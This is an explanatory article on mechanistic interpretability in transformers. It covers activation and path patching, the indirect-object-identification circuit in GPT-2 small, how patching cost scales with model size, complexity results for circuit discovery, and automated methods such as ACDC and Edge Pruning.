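# How circuits combine in large neural networks, and how automated patching scales with model size

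## What is a circuit, and how does patching find one?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained network by taking its computation apart. Training creates these algorithms by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network predicts well, and no labels explain what the numbers do.

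Most of this research is on transformers, the type of network used in current language models. The standard experiment is patching, in which a researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. A large change means the copied values matter to the behaviour.

In the classic case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model of about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it with IOI as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

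### The transformer as a graph

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation. In between, each token position has a vector of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token combined with information about its position. It then goes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds to it twice. Leaving out a rescaling step, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two additions as:

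- x′ = x + attention(x)
- next x = x′ + MLP(x′)

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into logits.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms each position separately. Each attention layer has 12 heads, 144 in all, and only heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives to that key's position. The head then mixes the values in proportion to attention, applies one more linear step, and adds the result to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up, although programmers usually write the layer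 as a single operation.

Whatever a component (a head or an MLP block) adds to the stream stays there unless a later component cancels it, so any component can directly affect any later one, even across many layers. In the resulting graph, the nodes are the units a researcher has chosen, here components, and an edge is the direct influence of one node's output on another node's input. Most edges may have little effect, because a head in a small model reads and writes through only about 64 dimensions, and two heads that use different parts of the stream hardly interact.

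A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that researchers claim is responsible for one behaviour. Its nodes can be components, such as heads and MLP blocks, or features, which are directions in the network's internal space that each stand for one concept. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the word "circuit" first referred to connections between features, and later work extended it to components.

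### Activation patching

The experiment needs two prompts and a number. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, the corrupted prompt is a close match that does not, and the metric measures the behaviour. For IOI a suitable pair is:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

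The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 clean prompts from 15 templates and found a mean difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. That percentage compares only the two names. The average probability of the right name was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that the model's accuracy on the task was 79.7%. In the corrupted prompts the names' roles are swapped, so the same subtraction gives about −3.56.

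Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with its stored clean value. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.

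The effect of the patch is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. A head that raised the difference from −3.56 to zero would score 0.5. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other component.

Patching can also go the other way, with corrupted values put into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Putting clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted values into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

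Suppose that a node C works only if both A and B supply the right input. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, whereas corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Noising therefore finds all three nodes, while denoising finds only C. If C needs just one of the two, the situation reverses, because corrupting A does no damage while B is intact and restoring either one is enough. Denoising can also mislead when applied to a late component, whose stored clean value already reflects the clean output of everything before it. Patching that component can restore the answer without showing which earlier nodes contributed to it.

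The corrupted prompt also decides what the experiment can detect, since patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence. Applied to the clean prompt above, four of them look like this:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
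| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, with its place unchanged |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything that depends on the names |

None of the four reveals the parts of the model that represent "the next word is a name", because that is true in every row. The logit difference excludes these parts too, because a component that raises both names' logits equally leaves it unchanged. It is also roughly the sum of individual components' contributions, which is not true of probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most for these reasons, but they warn that a patch that merely damages the model can also raise it by lowering the wrong name's logit.

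Ablation is related to patching but cruder. It removes a node's information by replacing its value with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt (which is the same as noising). Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may never have received it in training. An average is less disruptive, but it can also fall outside the node's normal range of values.

### Path patching

Patching one head at a time found only part of the IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched each head over 500 prompts, using the first corruption in the table, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With the logit difference as the metric, this method detected three of the four heads in one important group and only one of the three that write the answer. It also doesn't show whether a detected head affects the output directly or through a later head.

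Path patching separates these cases by changing a head's influence along chosen edges only. Wang and colleagues introduced it for IOI, with prompts containing three unrelated names as the corrupted set. To test whether head h directly influences a receiver R, which might be the query input of a later head, they made four runs:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store all values.
2. Run the clean prompt and store all values.
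3. Run the clean prompt with h set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. MLP blocks recompute. Record the input that R would now receive.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, giving R that recorded input and letting everything after R recompute. Measure the logit difference.

Because the other heads stay frozen in the third run, the change can reach R only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

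*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. For example, a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path. To test the hypothesis that f₁ does not use f₀'s output, a researcher can replace only the first x with a different input and check that the network's output barely changes. A claim about nodes alone cannot express this hypothesis, because f₀ and f₁ may both matter even if the edge between them does not.

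### Three ways for heads to compose

An attention head takes in the residual stream through its queries, keys and values, and an earlier head can influence it through any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves from there. Two heads linked by V-composition behave like one "virtual" head that moves information in two hops.

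Their main example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" appears again later. At "urs", an early head called the previous token head has already added to the stream the information that the preceding token was "D". The induction head forms its keys from that stream, and this link between the two heads is called K-composition. The induction head's query at the second "D" matches the key at "urs", so it attends there and raises the logit of "urs".

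This account is incomplete even in a very small model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. They scored each set of paths on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as assuming the induction heads do nothing, and 100% reproduces the model's loss on every example. The minimal set scored 28.2%. A revised set, which mainly added paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, scored 48.6%.

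### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first path-patched every head to the logits and found a few late heads with a large direct effect. They then looked for the heads that feed into those, and repeated this step towards the input. The circuit they found follows a procedure that a person might use, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

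| Group of heads | Number | Attends from → to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | word after first "John" → first "John" | "John came before", to the keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" → first "John" | where "John" stood earlier, to the S-inhibition heads, mainly through their values |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" → word after first "John" | the same information by another route |
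| S-inhibition | 4 | last word → second "John" | a signal against "John", to the queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 3 | last word → "Mary" | "Mary", to the logits |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last word → "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |

Ablating the name movers causes eight more heads, the backup name movers, to take over the copying. With them, the circuit has 26 heads. Each head counts only at particular token positions, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs. It uses all three kinds of composition.

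The evidence for the separate roles varies in strength. It is good for the name movers, which give the indirect object an average attention of 0.59. When the researchers computed what each name mover would write if it attended fully to some name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads could signal which name to avoid or which position to avoid, so the researchers separated the two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reverse (the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name). The heads therefore pass on mostly position information. Among the earlier groups, one duplicate token head and two induction heads fit their descriptions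 only loosely.

If the model finds the answer by discarding the duplicated name, as the circuit suggests, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of John. They conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

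### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A list of heads with plausible roles could still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria. M is the full model, and C is the circuit, run with every head outside it ablated. Ablating a head means replacing its output with its average over three-name prompts built on the same template, which removes the names' identities but keeps the grammar. F is the average logit difference.

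A circuit has high **faithfulness** if it performs about as well as the full model, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46, compared with a full-model score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Later benchmarks base their scores on this kind of measurement.

**Completeness** means that the circuit and the model still perform similarly when the same nodes are removed from both. For every set K of nodes in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If the model contains two parallel mechanisms and the researcher has found only one, the circuit can be perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that mechanism from both makes the circuit fail while the model still works using the other.

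**Minimality** means that the circuit has no unnecessary nodes. For each node v, there should be some set K of other nodes such that removing v after removing K clearly changes F.

The IOI circuit did well on minimality, with each head accounting for at least 1% of the original logit difference in some setting. It failed the hardest test of completeness. There are too many sets K to try them all. Testing random sets and whole groups of heads revealed no problem, but a search that added one node at a time to K, to make the disagreement as large as possible, found sets where it reached 3.09.

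The 87% also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers ablated only heads and left all the MLP blocks running. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later blocks together pushed the logit difference down to −1.1, so the circuit relies on parts that the diagram omits. The fuller circuit was also no more faithful than a cut-down version of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, which had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a circuit that misses some of the helpful heads can make up the loss by leaving out the harmful ones.

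### Two difficulties

The IOI study examined one behaviour in one small model. Repeating it across a large model is difficult partly because it takes so many experiments. Each patch needs at least one run of its own, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of nodes or edges tested, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey. GPT-2 small already has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one can feed the other, through any of three inputs. A circuit is also specific to a behaviour, metric and pair of prompts, so changing any of these requires a new search.

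The second difficulty is that circuits share heads and interact, which would be a problem even if patching took no compute. Most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affect the next token when the model reads repeated strings of random tokens, a task unrelated to indirect objects. The induction heads, known from other research for continuing sequences, mark a position in IOI. Heads share work, replace one another and counteract one another, so a separate diagram for every behaviour would not show what happens when many circuits run in the same residual stream at once.

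## How fast does the cost of exact patching grow?

Each patch needs its own run of the model, so the total compute for patching every node or every edge once is the number of patches times the compute per run times the number of prompt pairs. The number of patches and the compute per run both grow with model size.

### Counting the edges

Take a transformer with L layers, each with H attention heads and one MLP block. Every head has separate query, key and value inputs, so each layer has 3H + 1 inputs that earlier nodes can influence. Number the layers from 0. The heads in layer l can receive information from the embedding and from the H + 1 components in each of the l earlier layers, which makes 1 + l(H + 1) senders. The MLP block runs after the heads of its own layer, so it has H further senders. The number of edges that end in layer l is therefore:

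- (3H + 1)(1 + l(H + 1)) + H

The logits also receive an edge from the embedding and from every component, which adds L(H + 1) + 1. Summing over all layers gives the total:

- edges = (3H + 1)(L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2) + HL + L(H + 1) + 1

For GPT-2 small, where L and H are both 12, this is 37 × 870 + 144 + 157 = 32,491 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the rounded figure of 32,000. Most of the edges (28,512) run from one head to another, and the rest involve the embedding, an MLP block or the logits.

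The number of edges grows with the square of depth because the residual stream carries every earlier output forward to later layers. It also grows with the square of the number of heads per layer. If each layer could read only from the layer before it, the number of edges would grow in proportion to depth. The edges add computation only when a researcher tests them separately, because in a normal run the model just adds each output to a running sum.

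In many recent models, several heads share the same keys and values, which lowers the number of edges. With G shared sets per layer, the term 3H in the formula becomes H + 2G. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,592,881 edges if every head has its own keys and values, but 805,681 if each layer has eight shared sets.

### From edges to compute

One run takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, because the model multiplies each weight by a value and adds the result to a sum. (This estimate leaves out comparing positions in attention, which takes little compute for short prompts.) A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 65 times as much compute per run as GPT-2 small. If it has 32 layers of 32 heads, it also has 49 times as many edges, so an exact edge sweep takes roughly 3,000 times as much compute.

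The table assumes 200 pairs of 20-token prompts, separate keys and values for every head, and a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

| Model | Components | Edges | Cost of edge sweep relative to GPT-2 small | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 156 | 32,491 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 32 layers of 32 heads, 8 billion parameters | 1,056 | 1,592,881 | about 3,000 | 12 days |
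| 80 layers of 64 heads, 70 billion parameters | 5,200 | 39,667,961 | about 700,000 | 7 years |

Across these three models, the compute needed for an edge sweep grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A sweep over components alone needs much less compute and, on the same assumptions, takes about eight hours for the largest model's 5,200 components.

A program can use less compute than the table suggests by storing the values from the layers before the patch instead of recomputing them. This saves about two-thirds of the work in an edge sweep, because most edges end in late layers. The saving is similar for all three models, so it hardly changes the ratios. Running many patches in parallel takes less time but the same total compute.

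The number of prompt pairs is the only factor researchers can choose freely. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) defines a node's contribution as the size of its average effect over a distribution of prompt pairs, so an exact calculation has to repeat the sweep for every pair in the distribution. Using fewer pairs takes less compute, but makes the average depend more on which prompts the researcher picked.

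### Smaller nodes

These counts treat each head or MLP block as one node and ignore token positions. Conmy and colleagues list finer nodes, including individual neurons and a separate node for each position. Splitting by position multiplies the edge count by the prompt length, since the residual stream carries information forward within a position. The IOI sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges become about 450,000.

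The count is much higher for neurons. Kramár and colleagues report 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.6 million neurons at each position. Patching each node once for a single prompt pair would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 120 years on the processor assumed above. Patching every edge would be infeasible, because there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ pairs of neurons within the same position. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects with gradients and use exact patches only for the nodes that look most important.

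### Pairs, paths and subsets

A full sweep over nodes or edges still tests them one at a time. To measure an interaction between two nodes, a researcher has to patch both at once and compare the result with their separate effects. This matters when one node can make up for another. Patching the edge between the two nodes is a different experiment.

| What the researcher patches | GPT-2 small | 32 layers of 32 heads |
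|---|---|---|
| Single components | 156 | 1,056 |
| Single edges | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |
| Pairs of components | 12,090 | 557,040 |
| Pairs of edges | 528 million | 1.3 trillion |
| Complete paths from embedding to logits | 3 × 10²² | 2 × 10⁷³ |
| Subsets of components | 9 × 10⁴⁶ | 8 × 10³¹⁷ |

With n components, the numbers of edges and component pairs grow roughly with n², while the number of subsets is 2ⁿ, which doubles with each added component.

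The number of paths multiplies with depth because a path has new options at every layer. It can skip the attention layer or pass through one of H heads by any of three inputs, which gives 3H + 1 options. It can then skip the MLP block or pass through it, which doubles the total. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of paths by 2(3H + 1), or 74 in GPT-2 small. A thirteenth layer would add only 5,834 edges to that model but would multiply its number of paths by 74. The researchers who found the IOI circuit avoided this growth by working backwards from the logits and following only the heads with a large effect. They could have missed a path whose last step looked unimportant by itself.

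### Which circuit questions are hard?

An algorithm might find the best circuit without trying every subset, just as a route planner finds the shortest route without listing every route, so the huge number of subsets doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Complexity theorists study whether such an algorithm can exist. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

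Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this theory to MLPs, with individual neurons as the nodes. They distinguished local questions, which concern particular inputs, from global ones, which concern every possible input. They found that most of the questions are intractable.

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
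| Can a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output by itself? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can k neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the ablation of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
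| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one neuron known to be indispensable? | polynomial time | open |

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. Checking a proposed circuit on one input only requires running the circuit and the model once each. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is also in NP itself. No polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The class coNP contains the problems for which a "no" answer is easy to check, and #P contains counting problems. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that are probably harder than any in NP, because even checking one proposed circuit may require a search through all inputs.

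The proof that small sufficient circuits are hard to find starts with the clique problem, which is the NP-hard task of deciding whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to one another. The researchers turned any graph into a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each point, one for each connection and one output neuron. A connection neuron fires only if the neurons for both its endpoints are present, and the output neuron fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 connection neurons fire. A circuit of at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons that still makes the output fire has room for exactly k points and all the connections among them, so finding one means finding a clique.

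This network has only four layers, so keeping a model shallow doesn't make the problem easy. Adolfi and colleagues also found that, for most questions, the exponential part of the running time can't depend only on something small, such as the depth, the number of inputs or the size of the requested circuit, unless a second conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], is false. The robustness question in the fifth row is an exception, because the exponential part depends only on the size of the set under test. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets to try, however large the network is. Approximation doesn't generally help either. For example, the researchers ruled out efficient algorithms that guarantee a sufficient circuit whose size is within a fixed amount of the smallest possible, or proportionally as close to it as desired.

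### Easier versions of a minimal circuit

The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which is faithful but stops being faithful when one particular node is removed. The other nodes may all be unnecessary. To find such a circuit, an algorithm can order the nodes and consider removing more and more of them. Because the full network is faithful and the empty one isn't, some single removal must break the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point after very few checks.

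Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place this idea in a scale of four kinds of minimality. Their example has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", under which two equal values cancel. Combining all six nodes with ⊕ gives x₂, so a faithful circuit must output x₂ for every input.

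| Kind of minimality | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit contains two nodes that cancel each other, so removing both does no damage, but removing only one does. The minimality test for the IOI circuit would also miss this, because it checks only whether removing each node matters in some setting. The subset-minimal circuit has no removable part, but it computes x₂ in a needlessly roundabout way.

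Better guarantees require more faithfulness checks. Hadad and colleagues show that for n nodes or edges, the halving method needs a number of checks proportional to log n, and a single greedy pass, which tries to remove each element once, needs n. Repeating the pass until every remaining element is indispensable can take on the order of n² checks. For the edges of GPT-2 small, that is about 15 checks for halving, 32,491 for a single pass and about a billion for repeated passes. For the 32-layer model, the figures are about 21, 1.6 million and 2.5 trillion. Each check takes at least one run per prompt, and far more compute if it has to prove that the circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of inputs.

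### Which assumptions still hold?

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which was still an open question when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026). More precise claims about running time often rested on the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time exponential in the number of variables. A proof by an OpenAI model refuted this hypothesis in October 2026.

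Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several results that had depended on the hypothesis. One was that no algorithm for finding a clique of k points does much better than trying every combination. Such bounds may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them or any lower bound on circuit search derived from them. The hypothesis had also implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe that conjecture without disproving it.

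The new algorithm doesn't make circuits easier to find in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete questions can be translated into logical formulas and given to existing SAT solvers, which often work well despite the worst-case difficulty. However, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow also notes that the result doesn't extend to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

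### Are trained networks as hard as the worst case?

An NP-hardness proof shows that no fast algorithm works for every network, assuming P ≠ NP. The networks in these proofs encode problems such as clique, and training might never produce similar networks. The proofs also treat neurons as nodes. Since transformers contain MLP blocks, the results apply to searches for neuron-level circuits in transformers, but they apply less directly to graphs whose nodes are whole heads and blocks.

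Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. For example, if many circuits can produce the same behaviour, an algorithm is more likely to find one, although the researcher then has several competing explanations. They think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is fairly weak, since a poor algorithm can also fail when the search is easy.

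Known structure can make an exact check easier, as a related problem shows. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied removing input features rather than nodes, and proved that checking a single removal over all possible inputs is coNP-complete in general. But for a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, Simas settled the question for all 4.3 billion possible inputs by comparing the tree's leaves. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 test inputs, but preserving the predictions on all possible inputs took fifteen. A transformer has no such leaves to compare, so a researcher would first have to find another structure that makes the check possible.

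Most automated methods don't find the smallest circuit. An algorithm that removes one edge at a time runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues consider it unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem. It is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may still contain many nodes that the behaviour doesn't need.

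## How do search and pruning algorithms find circuits automatically?

Researchers who found circuits by hand mostly followed the same routine, which Conmy and colleagues set out in three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a metric.
2. Choose the units of the graph, such as heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons.
3. Patch repeatedly, removing whatever the behaviour does not need, until a small subgraph remains.

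ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates only the third step, the search for the circuit. A person still picks the prompts and the units, and afterwards works out what each part of the circuit does. The same is true of most later methods, which replace ACDC's search with one that takes less compute.

### ACDC removes one edge at a time

ACDC starts with the full graph G and a working copy H. Removing an edge from H means patching it with the sender's corrupted value. The algorithm then runs as follows:

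1. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
2. Take the next node and go through the edges that enter it.
3. For each edge, run the model with that edge removed, along with all those removed earlier.
4. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. When no nodes remain, return H.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the full model gives token y the probability P(y) and the subgraph gives it Q(y), the divergence is the sum of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all tokens. Its minimum is zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions agree, so no subgraph can score better than the full model on this metric, whereas a subgraph can have a larger logit difference than the full model.

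An example graph has an input, a head A, a later head B and an output, joined by five edges. The threshold is 0.1, and the numbers are invented.

| Edge tried | KL before | KL without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | remove |
| A → B | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.86 | keep |
| input → B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | remove |
| input → A | 0.09 | 1.30 | 1.21 | keep |

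The circuit is input → A → B → output. The algorithm compares each trial removal with the current subgraph, so small losses can add up. The two removals produce a combined loss of 0.09, and a third with a loss of 0.05 would also pass, even though it would bring the total to 0.14, above the threshold.

When either of two inputs is enough to produce the same output, the order in which ACDC tests edges determines which input it keeps. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When x and y are both 1, the output is 1. Setting x to zero leaves the output at 1, so ACDC removes that edge. Setting y to zero as well would change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps the second edge. Testing y first would have kept x instead. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a discovery method that accounts for interactions between parts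 of the model.

### What ACDC found in GPT-2 small

In 2023 Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that researchers had already studied by hand. One was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. The metric for this run was the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, not the KL divergence.

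An ACDC run on IOI with 50 prompts from one template took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor (GPU). To save time, the researchers gave each head a single input instead of separate query, key and value inputs. Runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. The 8-minute run found nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, but no negative name movers. A threshold about 14 times lower produced a circuit with 443 edges, which included negative name movers and several heads that the original study had not reported. When the metric was the logit difference, ACDC never found the negative name movers, because removing them increases the logit difference.

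Other choices mattered as much as the threshold. The researchers scored how well ACDC separated the edges of known circuits from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Ablation with corrupted prompts | 0.87 |
| IOI | Ablation with zeros | 0.54 |
| Reversing a list | Ablation with corrupted prompts | 0.20 |
| Reversing a list | Ablation with zeros | 1.00 |
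| Greater-than | KL divergence as metric | 0.85 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference as metric | 0.46 |

The list-reversing model was a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true circuit was known. For the other two tasks, the reference was a circuit found by hand, which may contain errors. No single setting worked best everywhere, and a researcher studying a new behaviour has no reference circuit to help choose the settings.

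### Learning a mask

ACDC has to finish one trial before it can start the next. A learned mask makes all the decisions together. In subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021 and Conmy and colleagues adapted for circuits, each node has a mask m between 0 and 1 and passes on this mixture:

- m × clean value + (1 − m) × corrupted value

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the KL divergence plus a penalty for every node kept. After training, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

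The count of kept nodes changes in whole steps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Mask methods therefore make the masks random during training. For each mask, the program draws a random number, shifts it by a learned amount and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It then stretches that range to −0.1 to 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A mask can therefore be exactly 0 or exactly 1, but its probability of being above 0 changes smoothly with the learned amount. The penalty is based on these probabilities instead of the count.

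Subnetwork probing scored 0.82 on IOI, slightly below ACDC, and also found only one input of the toy OR circuit. In a further test, the researchers shuffled the models' weights so that the models no longer performed the task. Subnetwork probing still found subgraphs that partly reproduced the original model's behaviour with zero ablation, and to some extent with corrupted prompts. An optimiser with this much freedom can produce behaviour that the model does not have, so a good score on the training objective is weak evidence that a circuit is real.

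### Edge Pruning

Subnetwork probing selects nodes and keeps every edge between them. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on the edges instead. If node j sends the clean value yⱼ and the corrupted value ỹⱼ, and the edge to node i has the mask zⱼᵢ, then node i receives:

- the sum over all earlier nodes j of zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ

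Training minimises the average KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, while requiring the circuit to leave out at least a chosen share of the edges. This share rises gradually during training. Each node also has its own mask, which can switch off all its outgoing edges at once. Without these node masks, training tended to stall with too many edges left.

The method uses a lot of memory. Each node reads a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to keep them all separately instead of adding them up in one residual stream. In GPT-2 small, that means storing 157 vectors per token position, counting the embedding.

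Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of IOI with 30 templates. Each method ran on one H100 GPU and removed about 96.6% of the edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
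| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC circuit was worse than guessing. Edge Pruning's running time hardly depends on dataset size because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 examples. Edge Pruning's advantage was much smaller on easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template.

### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

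The largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model that has 3.87 million edges in this kind of graph. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". Bhaskar and colleagues ran two searches for a circuit, one with an instruction in the prompt and one with three worked examples. Each search used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, or about 1,120 GPU-hours.

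| Prompt | Edges kept | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82% | 90% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

Both circuits have less than 0.04% of the full model's edges and nearly its accuracy. The results in the last column are less impressive, because the answer is always "True" or "False" and each circuit still disagrees with the model on about one expression in ten. Part of each circuit's accuracy therefore comes from expressions it answers differently from the model.

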